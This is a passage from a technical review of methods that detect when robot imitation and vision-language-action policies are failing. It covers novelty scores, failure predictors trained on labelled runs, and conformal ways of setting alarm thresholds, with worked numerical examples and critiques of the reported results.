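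Xu and colleagues interpret the end point as a noise sample, which is less likely the further it lies from zero. More simply, logpZO is similar to a reconstruction error, but measured on the policy's features instead of pixels. At the start of the line, the network's input contains O but no information about Z, which is zero on average, so its best prediction is −O and the end point for a familiar observation is close to zero. For example, if an embedding had a single number and its value in the demonstrations was 2, the network would learn to output about −2 there. If it later received 6 and extrapolated to −4, the end point would be 2 and the score 4.

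Another of their scores, random network distillation, uses a network with fixed random weights. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's output on the demonstrations, and the difference between their outputs tends to grow on unfamiliar inputs. In this version, the input includes the planned action as well as the observation.

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and wiping up a spill with two arms. In simulation, logpZO was among the three most accurate scores in 11 of 16 comparisons, and random network distillation in 10. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots when the best score for each setting was picked afterward, so an engineer who has to choose one in advance should expect somewhat less. logpZO took about 0.04 seconds per step, while STAC, the consistency check by Agia and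 colleagues, took 1.45 seconds because it sampled 256 action chunks each time.

The alarms often coincided with a visible accident, such as a part slipping out of the gripper. An alarm at that point helps keep the robot from carrying on with an empty gripper, but it comes too late to prevent the drop. Xu and colleagues also noticed that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

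### World models as novelty detectors

Some problems are invisible in a single image. If an object is more slippery than it was in the demonstrations, each image may look normal even though the movement between images is wrong. A world model, which predicts the next observation from recent observations and actions, can detect such problems.

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, trained a small world model only on successful runs, encoded with the Cosmos Tokenizer. The model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every number in the next code, and the average standard deviation is the score. In a simulated task where a diffusion policy pushes a T-shaped block, the score was generally higher when they changed the block's colour and when they halved or removed its friction.

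They then tested it on recordings of a two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre. The world model's uncertainty classified 92.0% of recordings correctly, compared with 89.3% for logpZO and 61.0% for an autoencoder's reconstruction error. But the test set contained only seven successes and nine failures, so the lead over logpZO is less than half a recording. A technician was steering the robot remotely, so the test measured how well the score detects dropped cables, not an imitation policy's mistakes.

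A predicted standard deviation estimates how much the next observation varied in training (aleatoric uncertainty), so, like the diffusion loss in Diff-DAgger, it need not rise on unfamiliar inputs. In these tests it usually did. It also rose when the gripper tried to grasp a cable, an action that was rare in the training data but not a failure. Ward and colleagues expect further false alarms from harmless changes, such as a different background colour.

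### Kernel-variance heads

The scores above all require training a further network. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, by Keller and colleagues, replaces this with a formula applied to the embeddings of a finished policy. They call each such calculation a kernel-variance head:

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

Here z is the embedding of the current observation and Z is the set of embeddings from the demonstrations. The kernel k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/(2ℓ²)) measures similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth ℓ. k(z, Z) is the list of similarities between the current observation and every demonstrated one, and k(Z, z) is the same list as a column. K is the table of similarities among the demonstrated observations, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps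 the calculation stable.

With one demonstrated observation at distance r, the formula reduces to

u = 1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 0.001, the score is about 0.001 at the demonstrated observation, 0.63 at a distance of one bandwidth, 0.98 at two and 0.9999 at three.

The matrix K matters once there is more than one demonstration. Suppose a second demonstrated observation lies one bandwidth from the current observation, on the opposite side from the first. The similarity between the two demonstrated observations is only exp(−2) = 0.14, so the second adds mostly new information, and the score falls from 0.63 to 0.35. If the second is an exact copy of the first, the score stays at 0.63. The head therefore works like a count of nearby demonstrations that largely ignores repeats.

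The formula gives the variance of a Gaussian process, which does not depend on the values the process is meant to predict, so the head needs no actions, record of successes or training. Fitting it requires one pass of the policy over the demonstrated observations and one matrix factorisation, which takes less than a second for about 1,500 observations. The computation grows with the cube of the number of observations, and Keller and colleagues used up to about 10,000.

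The distances are meaningful only if the embedding's coordinates have comparable scales. The usual correction rescales each direction by how much the training data varies along it, but this is unstable when there are many directions and few examples. Ho and colleagues had this problem with the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the same correction. It caught every unfamiliar video but tended to flag any new video, even a good one. After they stabilised it, it was much less able to separate good videos from unfamiliar ones. Keller and colleagues also use a stabilised correction, with settings chosen through limited, informal experiments. They did not compare their heads with distance scores that need equally little compute, so it is unclear how much of the performance comes from the Gaussian process.

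Keller and colleagues tested two versions, a context head and a decoder head. The context head reads the output of the VLA's backbone, which already combines the images, instruction and arm state. The decoder head reads a late layer of the action head, close to the final action. The policy was SmolVLA, a small flow-based VLA, and the target was LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks. The initial training data covered only three of these tasks. They compared the heads with scores from an ensemble of two policies, including velocity-field disagreement and GU, which uses a Gaussian approximation of the policies' predictions.

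| Score | Policies needed | Rank correlation with task failure | Success after 75 requests for demonstrations | GPU-minutes to score 500 starting situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context head | 1 | 0.77 | 65.7% | 0.8 |
| Decoder head | 1 | 0.75 | 61.8% | 8.9 |
| Velocity-field disagreement | 2 | 0.75 | 61.9% | 38.8 |
| GU | 2 | 0.66 | 64.4% | 13.8 |
| Random requests | 1 | – | 54.7% | – |

With only three training runs per method, the differences between the guided methods are too small to rank them, but the heads clearly matched the ensemble. The correlation is a weak test, since counting each task's demonstrations gave 0.82. The heads also had the advantage of never selecting a demonstration the policy already had, because a new demonstration's score drops to its minimum as soon as the head is refitted. About six of the 75 requests guided by velocity-field disagreement were repeats.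 That method also ended below the 67.1% that Römer and colleagues reported for it.

The saving in computation is much clearer. Scoring the 500 situations was almost 50 times faster with the context head than with velocity-field disagreement, because the policy computes the necessary embeddings anyway. In each round of requests, preparation and scoring together took about one GPU-minute with the context head. Velocity-field disagreement took 44, mostly to fine-tune the second policy. The scoring speedup would probably be smaller compared with the simplified versions of velocity-field disagreement, which Römer and colleagues found to lose little accuracy.

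### Separate heads for each input

Because heads take so little compute, one policy can have several. Keller and colleagues attached one to each camera, one to the instruction and one to the arm state, each receiving its input before the network mixes it with the others. They then changed one thing at a time in the starting observation. The numbers below are AUROC values for telling changed observations from unchanged ones, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

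| Change | Scene camera | Wrist camera | Instruction | Arm state | Context head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction reworded strongly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Scene camera turned by 6° and shifted by 4 cm | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Wrist image blacked out | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Reported gripper position wrong by 3 cm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
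| Instruction from another task, naming absent objects | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

The values near 0.50 in the separate heads are expected, since a head cannot respond to a change in an input it does not read. The affected head's response matters more, because it could help a person decide whether to check a camera or reword the instruction. Nobody has yet shown that such hints lead to better repairs.

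In the last row, both the instruction and the scene are familiar, and only the combination is new. All four separate heads miss it, but the context head detects it because it reads the inputs after they have been combined. Across 17 kinds of change, the average AUROC was 0.81 for the context head, 0.86 for the decoder head and 0.80 for velocity-field disagreement. When the changes came in the middle of a run, the averages were 0.80, 0.79 and 0.76, in the same order.

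### The gap between unfamiliarity and failure

Policies often succeed on unfamiliar inputs. Xu and colleagues raised a camera by 10 centimetres partway through a simulated task in which a robot puts a can in a bin. The policy had never trained with the camera in that position, but it succeeded in 84% of 2,000 runs, compared with 98% when the camera stayed in place. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would have raised a false alarm in most of these runs. In tests on real robots with a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, several scores whose thresholds were calibrated only on familiar conditions flagged most runs, including nearly all the successful ones. Xu and colleagues reply that many of those successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. This is reasonable for some uses, but it means the detector is supposed to detect poor execution as well as failure to complete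 the task.

Unfamiliarity predicts failure, but imperfectly. Across the changes that Keller and colleagues made to starting observations, the rank correlation between how easily a score detected a change and how much the change reduced success was 0.75 to 0.79. Mild noise in the camera images raised the wrist-camera head's score (AUROC 0.82) without any observed loss of success. Among the changes that the decoder head detected almost perfectly, some reduced success by less than 20 percentage points and others made the policy fail every time. Changes to the scene, such as moved objects, were harder to detect but reduced success by about 40 points. How well detectors of unfamiliar inputs work therefore depends on which changes the policy can tolerate, which helps explain why they did well in the single fixed workspace of Lee and Har but raised many false alarms in the more varied tests of Römer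 and colleagues.

A detector can also miss an unfamiliar input if the embedding doesn't preserve what is unusual about it. Training shapes a policy's encoder only to produce the right actions, so the encoder may discard properties of the input that didn't affect the demonstrated actions. Inputs that differ only in those properties then get nearly the same embedding. This is called feature collapse, and no distance measure on the embeddings can recover the lost difference.

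The wrong gripper position in the table comes closest to a measured case. The context head scored 0.50, which is chance, while the head that read the arm state directly scored 1.00. The encoder may not be the main cause, because the context head also receives the eight state values directly. They arrive in a list of 2,888 numbers that the head compresses to 512, and this compression could have hidden the error. A head that read only the policy's internal version of the arm state, after mixing, scored 0.69, which suggests that the policy's own processing also makes the error harder to detect. The direct head may do less well over a whole run, because the test used only starting observations, when the arm is normally in its home position and a three-centimetre error is easy to notice.

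Finally, policies fail on familiar inputs. Xu and colleagues' policy for assembling a small frame in simulation failed in 23% of 1,000 runs under the same conditions as the demonstrations. Keller and colleagues measured failure rates between 12% and 30% on the three LIBERO-10 tasks that SmolVLA had demonstrations for at the start, although the heads gave these tasks low scores. A detector that keeps running during the task can catch some of these failures, because a small mistake may lead to a state that no demonstration contains. It will miss a slightly loose grasp or an object placed slightly off target if the images still look like those of a successful run. A low score means that the policy had relevant examples, but it may still have learned the wrong action from them. Detecting those errors requires examples of the policy failing.

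## Predictors trained on past successes and failures

The third family of methods learns from the policy's own failures. Engineers run the finished policy many times, record how each run ends, and train a second model to recognise runs that are going wrong. Unlike a detector of unfamiliar inputs, this second model can learn that a slightly loose grasp often ends with a dropped cup and that a new tablecloth rarely matters. The usual procedure is:

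1. Run the policy on one or more tasks and store the observations at every step, or the policy's internal features.
2. Label each run as a success or a failure when it ends.
3. Train a small model that turns the record up to the current step into a failure score.
4. Choose a threshold using runs kept out of training, and raise an alarm when the score crosses it.

Failures are laborious to collect because the policy has to fail, often on a real robot, while someone watches, labels the run and resets the scene. The label also describes the whole run, but the predictor has to output a score at every step, and a run that ends in failure may have gone well for most of its length. Much of the work on these predictors is about how to treat the steps before anything went wrong.

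### Estimating the value of a state

In *Asking for Help*, Gokmen, Ho and Khansari (2023) trained a predictor for a mobile robot that opens latched doors in office buildings. The robot has to grasp the handle, turn it and drive through without hitting the frame. They had about 2,900 demonstrations, all successful, and about 9,000 runs by more than 100 earlier policies. People labelled the runs by hand over several months. The predictor was trained on the demonstrations and three quarters of the runs, and tested on the remaining quarter.

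Their method borrows the value function from reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and reward. The value of a state is the reward that the policy can expect from there on. Gokmen and colleagues set the final reward r to +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and gave each earlier step the target

G = γ^Δ × r

where Δ is the distance from that step to the end of the run and γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.98 and Δ counts time steps, the target in a failed run is −1 at the end, −0.82 ten steps earlier and −0.13 a hundred steps earlier. A successful run has a target of +0.13 at that last point, so the two outcomes have similar targets while little has been decided. Gokmen and colleagues also tried measuring Δ by how much the camera image changed, so that time spent standing still counted for less, and this worked slightly better than counting steps.

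The robot asked for help when the estimated value stayed below −0.15 for two seconds. On more than 2,000 test runs, this rule caught 81% of failures, and 86% of its alarms were correct. A classifier that gave every frame in a run the same label caught 74% of failures, and 73% of its alarms were correct. Reducing the delay to half a second made little difference. A setting that caught 97% of failures had a false-positive rate of 57%.

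The share of correct alarms depends on how often the policy fails. The reported accuracy of 89% implies that about a third of the test runs were failures, which is plausible for a mixture of earlier policies. The policy Gokmen and colleagues describe deploying fails 15% of the time. If the predictor caught the same share of failures and raised false alarms on the same share of successes, only about two thirds of its alarms would be correct.

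Every new version of the policy also makes the predictor somewhat out of date. Gokmen and colleagues assume that each version improves on the last, which would make values learned from older runs too pessimistic and lead the robot to ask for help too often. If retraining fixes one problem but introduces another, the old values may be too optimistic.

### One predictor for many tasks

A VLA can receive a new instruction at any time, so collecting thousands of labelled runs for each task is impractical, even though it may be worthwhile for a robot that opens doors all day. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a single predictor on several tasks and tested it on others.

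The predictor receives features from the VLA's last layer, just before the model converts them into an action. Gu and colleagues tried two versions. One uses a two-layer network to turn each step's features into a number between 0 and 1, and adds up these numbers over the run. The other uses an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step, and outputs a score between 0 and 1 at each step. Both are trained at every step on the run's final label, success or failure. Training takes less than a minute, and computing a score takes less than a millisecond.

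The largest set of simulated tasks was LIBERO-10, with 50 runs of each task and three of the ten tasks held out of training. Averaged over four combinations of policy and simulator, the two-layer version had an AUROC of 0.81 on new runs of the training tasks and 0.78 on the held-out tasks. The closest competitor on held-out tasks, which compared the current features with stored features from successful and failed runs, had 0.81 and 0.74. The VLA's features therefore probably provide most of the useful information, and the extra network adds a little.

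Gu and colleagues used a real Franka arm to collect 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, and held out three tasks at a time. The predictor's AUROC was 0.87 on the training tasks but only 0.64 on the held-out ones.

They suggest that this depends on whether failures resemble each other. When the VLA π0-FAST failed on LIBERO-10, its actions usually became unstable and the arm moved into odd positions, whatever the task. The features from these failures fell in one region, so the predictor could recognise similar failures in a new task. The failures on the real arm were more varied, and when Gu and colleagues plotted the features, they could not easily separate failed runs from successful ones.

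### Finding the moment when a run went wrong

If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, a label applied to every step teaches the predictor that the grasp was a failure too. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, still use only the final label, but assume that just some of the steps in a failed run reveal the problem. Their predictor is an LSTM that reads the VLA's features, and they train it with two losses. The first compares a failed run with a successful one:

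loss = max(0, m − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run)

Here m is the desired gap. Suppose m = 1, the scores in a failed run are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, and those in a successful run are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5, and training reduces it by raising the 0.8 and lowering the 0.3. The other scores do not affect the loss, so training does not penalise the low scores at the start of the failed run.

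The second loss takes the sharpest rise in a failed run's score as the moment of failure, and requires the average score after it to exceed the average before it by a set margin. In the example, the sharpest rise is from 0.2 to 0.7. The average is 0.15 before the rise and 0.75 after, so a margin of 0.5 is already satisfied. This loss hardly works alone, because the sharpest rise doesn't indicate failure until the first loss has shaped the scores. Park and colleagues report that the estimated moments of failure were close to the annotated ones, and that training with the annotated moments instead gave about the same accuracy.

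On LIBERO-10, the method's balanced accuracy on held-out tasks was 83% for the VLA OpenVLA and 89% for π0, compared with 78% and 80% for the two-layer version of SAFE. Averaged over training and held-out tasks, its lead over SAFE was four to five points. Park and colleagues also trained a version of their predictor with the final label at every step, and its balanced accuracy was about 19 percentage points lower. That comparison probably overstates the benefit of avoiding such labels, since SAFE also spreads the final label over the run and did much better than this version.

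Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, take another approach to the early steps. They want the predictor's probabilities to be calibrated, so that runs given a 70% chance of success succeed 70% of the time. They measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The score is also lower when predictions separate successes from failures. They prove that the policy's value function, which here is the probability of success given everything so far, achieves the lowest possible Brier score at each step. Standard methods for learning value functions therefore also produce calibrated predictors.

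The method they use, temporal-difference learning, trains each prediction to match the next one, and only the last prediction to match the outcome:

loss = Σ (f(hₜ) − f(hₜ₊₁))² + (f(h_T) − y)²

Here hₜ is the record up to step t, f is the predictor, y is the outcome, T is the last step, and the sum runs over every step before it. Suppose 20 runs reach a point where the robot holds a cup firmly, and 15 of them succeed. One of the five failed runs reached that grip by an unusual approach. A predictor trained on final labels learns that this approach leads to failure. Temporal-difference learning instead gives the approach a 75% chance of success, because it led to a firm grip, from which 15 of 20 runs succeeded. This makes better use of scarce data, as long as the record at the firm grip contains everything that matters for what follows.

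Francis-Meretzki and colleagues used this loss in SAFE's LSTM version and tested it on six combinations of policy and robot, with 21 choices of held-out tasks for each. The Brier score on held-out tasks improved in five of the six. On the Franka data, it fell from 0.288 to 0.215. Half of those runs failed, and always predicting a 50% chance of failure would have scored 0.25, which is better than the original predictor.

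Predictors with better-calibrated probabilities were not always better at separating failures from successes. On held-out tasks, the AUROC, which measures this separation, rose from 0.65 to 0.83 for π0 on LIBERO-10 and from 0.57 to 0.68 on the Franka data, but fell by about 0.04 for two other policies. In all six cases where the predictor was a network without memory, temporal-difference learning gave a lower AUROC than ordinary training on final labels.

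Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also trained predictors that received only the probabilities a VLA assigned to its actions, which helps when a company does not give access to the model's internal features. Gu and colleagues had found that simple averages and maxima of these probabilities were of little use. An LSTM trained with temporal-difference learning did much better. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, its AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.73, slightly above the best predictor that used internal features. Ordinary training reached 0.72, so most of the improvement over averages and maxima came from learning from the whole sequence. With another VLA, UniVLA, temporal-difference learning raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.70.

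### Judging an action before the robot executes it

Suppose a gripper is above a glass and the scene looks normal, but the next action chunk will close the gripper two centimetres too far to the left. A score based only on the camera image stays low until the glass tips over. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a second score that takes the planned actions into account.

One approach first trains a detector on camera images from successful and failed runs. The detector compresses each image into a short code and converts the code into a risk between 0 and 1. A second model then takes the current code and the planned actions, and predicts what the code will be after the robot executes them. The detector's final part, kept fixed after its training, converts the predicted code into a future risk. The system raises an alarm if either risk crosses its own threshold.

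With OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, the detector alone had a balanced accuracy of 74%, and its first alarm came on average 45% of the way through a failed run (a missed failure counts as 100%). The future risk alone had an accuracy of 76% and gave its first alarm at 41%, and the two together had an accuracy of 77% and gave theirs at 33%. With π0, the future risk was no more accurate than the detector and its alarms came barely earlier, but combining the two again gave earlier alarms. Having two chances to raise an alarm therefore seems to have helped more than looking ahead did.

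The training target may limit both scores. It is 0 throughout a successful run, and in a failed run it rises linearly from 0 at the first step to 1 at the last. If a robot does everything right until it drops the glass near the end, the detector is still trained to output a risk of 0.5 for the middle of the run.

### Clues that have nothing to do with mistakes

A predictor can learn anything that correlates with failure in its training runs, including how long a run has lasted. The LIBERO simulator stops a run when the robot succeeds but lets an unsuccessful one continue until the time limit, so failed runs are longer. Gu and colleagues point out that a score that only counts steps would perfectly separate failures from successes. In their LIBERO tests, they therefore compared all runs of a task at the step at which the shortest run ended. This makes the test fairer, but a predictor may still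 learn to count steps if its training runs differ in length. The first loss in Hide-and-Seek doesn't rule this out, because a score that rises steadily with time also peaks higher in longer runs.

The predictor may also learn which tasks are hard. In one of Gu and colleagues' simulated environments, a policy succeeded in 77%, 50%, 80% and 40% of its runs on four tasks. A predictor that recognised the task and output its failure rate, ignoring everything the robot did, would have an AUROC of about 0.69 on the four tasks combined.

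Two of their tests largely rule out these explanations. In the simulated environment with four tasks per robot, only one task was held out per robot, so recognising the task could not help, and every run continued to the time limit. The two-layer version still had an AUROC of 0.85. On the Franka arm, each task had equal numbers of successes and failures, and all runs of a given task had the same length, so the AUROC of 0.87 on training tasks must reflect something about the individual runs.

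With π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, the predictor had already identified 40% of the failures after one time step, before the robot had time to make a visible mistake. These alarms must depend mainly on the instruction and the starting scene. They could still usefully warn that a particular start often leads to failure, but they do not show that the predictor can recognise an error during the task.

### Training on changed scenes and instructions

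*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) examines a different weakness in these predictors, whose failure scores change with the robot's surroundings and instructions even when it is doing well. Engineers usually collect the runs for training a predictor and setting its threshold in tidy conditions, but the robot may later work among clutter, under different lighting or with reworded instructions. These changes alter the VLA's features and therefore the scores.

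Their remedy is to create such changes deliberately by adding distracting objects or changing the background, rewording the instruction without changing its meaning, or both. They then run the policy again and label the new outcome, because the policy may act differently under the changed conditions. These runs, which they call contrast sets, can go into the predictor's training data, the data for choosing the threshold, or both.

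They compared these options with SAFE under further changes, including new objects and tasks on the real robot. The numbers are F1 scores averaged over nine threshold settings.

| Policy and setting | Always raise an alarm | SAFE | Contrast sets in training only | Contrast sets for the threshold only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
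| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Contrast sets helped in every case, and most of the improvement in F1 came from using them in training. But with π0 on the real robot, every trained predictor scored lower than a rule that always raises an alarm. F1 doesn't count successful runs in which a predictor correctly raises no alarm, so that rule scores well when most runs fail, as they did here. Even so, a score of 0.54 means the predictor missed many failures, raised many false alarms or both. It had only 76 training runs, 32 of them from contrast sets. Rajaprakash and colleagues also report areas under a curve, but their calculation gives a rule that always raises an alarm a score of 0 instead of the usual 0.5, so these areas can't be compared with the AUROC values above.

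More training data from simulation may help. A predictor trained only on simulated runs, with a threshold set on real contrast sets, did better than one trained on the small real dataset. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that performance may still drop under changes missing from their contrast sets. The method therefore works best when engineers can anticipate those changes.

### New tasks and new kinds of failure

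Performance on held-out tasks varies widely between experiments:

| Source and predictor | Policy and tasks | Measure | Training tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, two-layer network | π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | AUROC | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Gu and colleagues, two-layer network | π0-FAST, real Franka arm | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, LSTM | π0-FAST, same Franka data | AUROC | 0.80 | 0.68 |
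| Park and colleagues, LSTM | π0, LIBERO-10 | Balanced accuracy | 89% | 89% |
| Park and colleagues, LSTM | π0.5, VLABench (simulated) | Balanced accuracy | 86% | 71% |
| Park and colleagues, LSTM | π0.5, real arm, cube tasks | Balanced accuracy | 97% | 91% |
| Park and colleagues, LSTM | π0.5, real arm, kitchen tasks | Balanced accuracy | 97% | 97% |

The choice of tasks seems to matter about as much as the method. On VLABench, Hide-and-Seek barely beat a simple comparison with stored features, which reached 70% on held-out tasks. On the real kitchen tasks, SAFE's two-layer version did better on held-out tasks (88%) than on its training tasks (78%), probably because failures in the held-out tasks were easier to recognise or because the test was too small to measure the difference well.

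A robot can also fail at a held-out task in a familiar way. One that has never stacked bowls can still drop one, and a predictor trained on dropped cups may detect this. A direct test of whether a predictor detects new kinds of failure would exclude every run with a dropped object from training, then check whether the predictor detects drops. These experiments hold out tasks instead, so they give only indirect evidence. Transfer was good where failures looked alike across tasks, as with π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, and poor on the Franka arm, where failures were more varied. A predictor will therefore probably detect a known kind of failure in a new task more reliably than a failure unlike any in its training data.

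## Setting the alarm threshold and judging the alarms

A failure score becomes an alarm once someone sets a threshold at which the robot should stop or call for help. If the threshold is too low, the robot keeps interrupting runs that would have succeeded, and if it is too high, the alarm comes late or never. Because failures are scarce and future ones may look different, many monitors use conformal prediction to set the threshold from successful rollouts alone. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the general method, which uses any score to build sets of possible answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability. An alarm needs only the part of this method that chooses the threshold.

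### A threshold from 20 successful rollouts

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, keeps some data out of training and uses it only for the threshold. Suppose an engineer has n = 20 successful rollouts that played no part in training the score:

1. Compute the score at every step of each rollout and keep only the highest value, so that each rollout contributes one number.
2. Sort the 20 numbers.
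3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α and compute k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Use the k-th smallest number as the threshold, and raise an alarm in a new rollout if the score goes above it.

The next successful rollout will add a 21st number. If it comes from the same conditions as the other 20, an assumption called exchangeability, it is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the sorted order. It is above the 19th smallest of the original 20 only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/21, or 9.5%.

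For a 10% bound, k is 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, which rounds up to 19, so the threshold is the 19th smallest number. For 5%, k is 19.95, which rounds up to 20, so the threshold is the largest number and the false-alarm probability is 1/21, or 4.8%. For 4%, k is 20.16, which rounds up to 21, but there are only 20 numbers, so no finite threshold guarantees that bound. A 4% bound requires at least 24 rollouts, and a 1% bound requires at least 99. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful rollouts per task, the minimum for its 5% bound, so its threshold is the largest of the 19 numbers.

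Adding 1 to n matters with so few rollouts. Without it, the threshold would be the 90% point of the 20 numbers, the 18th smallest, and the false-alarm probability would be 3/21, or 14.3%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out the correction and therefore calls its error level approximate.

Keeping only the highest value from each rollout matters even more. If a rollout has 50 decisions and each has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, 99.5% of successful rollouts will contain at least one false alarm. Because STAC is a running sum, its last value is also its highest. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses this property to bound the chance of a false alarm at any point in a new successful rollout.

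### What the bound leaves open

The bound is an average over all the sets of 20 rollouts that the engineer might have collected, so the false-alarm rate for a particular set can exceed it. With the 19th smallest of 20 numbers as the threshold, the actual false-alarm rate has a 39% chance of exceeding 10% and a 7% chance of exceeding 20%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration examples, which typically keep the rate between 8% and 12%. Few robotics teams can collect that many successful rollouts for each task.

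The false-alarm bound is also an average over situations. Suppose 90% of a robot's successful runs involve bowls and 10% involve cups. A monitor that never raises an alarm for bowls and always raises one for cups satisfies a 10% bound, although it is useless for cups. Separate thresholds for bowls and cups would fix this, but each needs its own calibration rollouts. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee the bound in every individual situation without assumptions about the data.

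The bound does not limit missed failures, because the calibration uses no failures. Random scores would satisfy it, flagging about 10% of successes and about 10% of failures. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) states more generally that the guarantee depends on exchangeable scores, not on a correct model.

Bounding the probability of a missed failure requires failed rollouts. With 20 of them, an engineer could take the highest score from each and raise an alarm whenever a new rollout's score reaches the second-smallest of these 20 values. The probability of missing a new failure of the same kind would then be 2/21. If this threshold is lower than the one from the successes, no single threshold satisfies both bounds, and the engineer needs a score that better separates failures from successes.

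Most alarms can be false even when the bound is valid. Suppose a policy fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor catches 30 of these failures and flags 10% of the 950 successes. It raises 30 correct alarms and 95 false ones.

The most serious limitation is that new rollouts have to resemble the calibration rollouts. Ward and colleagues warn that operators' behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors all change the data, so the guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment. The many false alarms in Xu and colleagues' towel tests are one example. A change can also lower the scores and hide failures. Park and colleagues set their threshold on some tasks and applied it to others, because runs of a new task are not available in advance. The scores of successful runs looked similar on both groups, which is encouraging but not a guarantee. The guarantee therefore lapses when conditions change,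 which is also when the policy is less reliable and a monitor is needed.

### Thresholds that change during a run

Many scores rise and fall even in successful runs. A grasp may always look more uncertain than the approach to the object, so a constant threshold has to be high enough for the grasp and will miss a smaller but abnormal rise during the approach. *Foresight* (2026) uses a threshold that follows the usual course of the score:

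δₜ = μₜ + q × σₜ

Here μₜ is the average score of successful rollouts at step t, and σₜ measures how much their scores usually vary at that step. To find q, the engineer computes (sₜ − μₜ)/σₜ at every step of each calibration rollout, where sₜ is the rollout's score at step t. The engineer then keeps the highest value from each rollout and takes a high quantile of these values, as before. The bound again covers the whole run.

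Suppose the average score is 0.1 with a spread of 0.05 during the approach, and 0.4 with a spread of 0.1 during the grasp. If q is 2, the threshold is 0.2 during the approach and 0.6 during the grasp. A score of 0.3 during the approach would then raise an alarm, but it would not with a constant threshold of 0.6.

Park and colleagues compute μ and σ from one part of their successful rollouts and q from another, because a rollout that helped determine the average lies closer to it than a new one would. With 20 rollouts split in half, only ten remain for q, and the lowest possible bound rises from 4.8% to 1/11, or 9.1%.

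The steps being averaged also have to correspond across runs. If one run reaches the grasp at step 40 and another at step 70, their average at step 40 mixes two different parts of the task. Liu and colleagues tried matching runs by raw step count, by relative progress through the run, and by stage. Relative progress is hard to use live because the length of an unfinished run is unknown.

### Adjusting to an expert's answers

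If conditions change after calibration, the system can keep recalibrating while it works. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, present ConformalDAgger, which does this with an expert's corrections. The robot puts a margin around each action it predicts. Whenever the expert supplies an action, the system checks whether it falls inside the margin and updates the margin's width q:

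q ← q + (γ/p) × (err − α)

Here err is 1 if the expert's action was outside and 0 if it was inside, α is the target share of actions outside, γ is the step size, and p is the probability of getting an answer at that step. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and an answer at every step, the margin shrinks by 0.001 after each action inside and grows by 0.009 after each one outside. The margin stays about the same size if one action in ten is outside. If answers come only a fifth of the time, each update is five times as large. When the margin exceeds a set limit, the robot asks for help.

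In the long run, the share of expert actions outside the margin approaches α, even if new data don't resemble old data. This is an advantage over a fixed threshold, but a robot's task may end before the share gets close to α. If the expert answers at every step and γ is constant, the share after T steps is within (B + γ)/(γT) of α, where B is the largest possible error. If γ is a tenth of B and a run lasts 100 steps, this is 0.11, so up to 21% of actions could still fall outside the margin when α is 10%. ConformalDAgger also resets the margin at the start of every run. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is for an unlimited horizon and rely on experiments to show that the method is useful in shorter runs.

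In a simulated task, the expert changed where a cup should go after several rounds of training. The share of steps with expert input rose from about 20% to 60% with ConformalDAgger, but only to about 30% with EnsembleDAgger. An ensemble has difficulty detecting this change because its members' predictions still agree on the old goal. ConformalDAgger's policy also learned the new goal faster. On a real robot that wiped a line off a whiteboard, the expert switched from straight strokes to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger again led to more expert input and learned a clearer zigzag, but the comparison method there took its three predictions from a single diffusion policy rather than a true ensemble.

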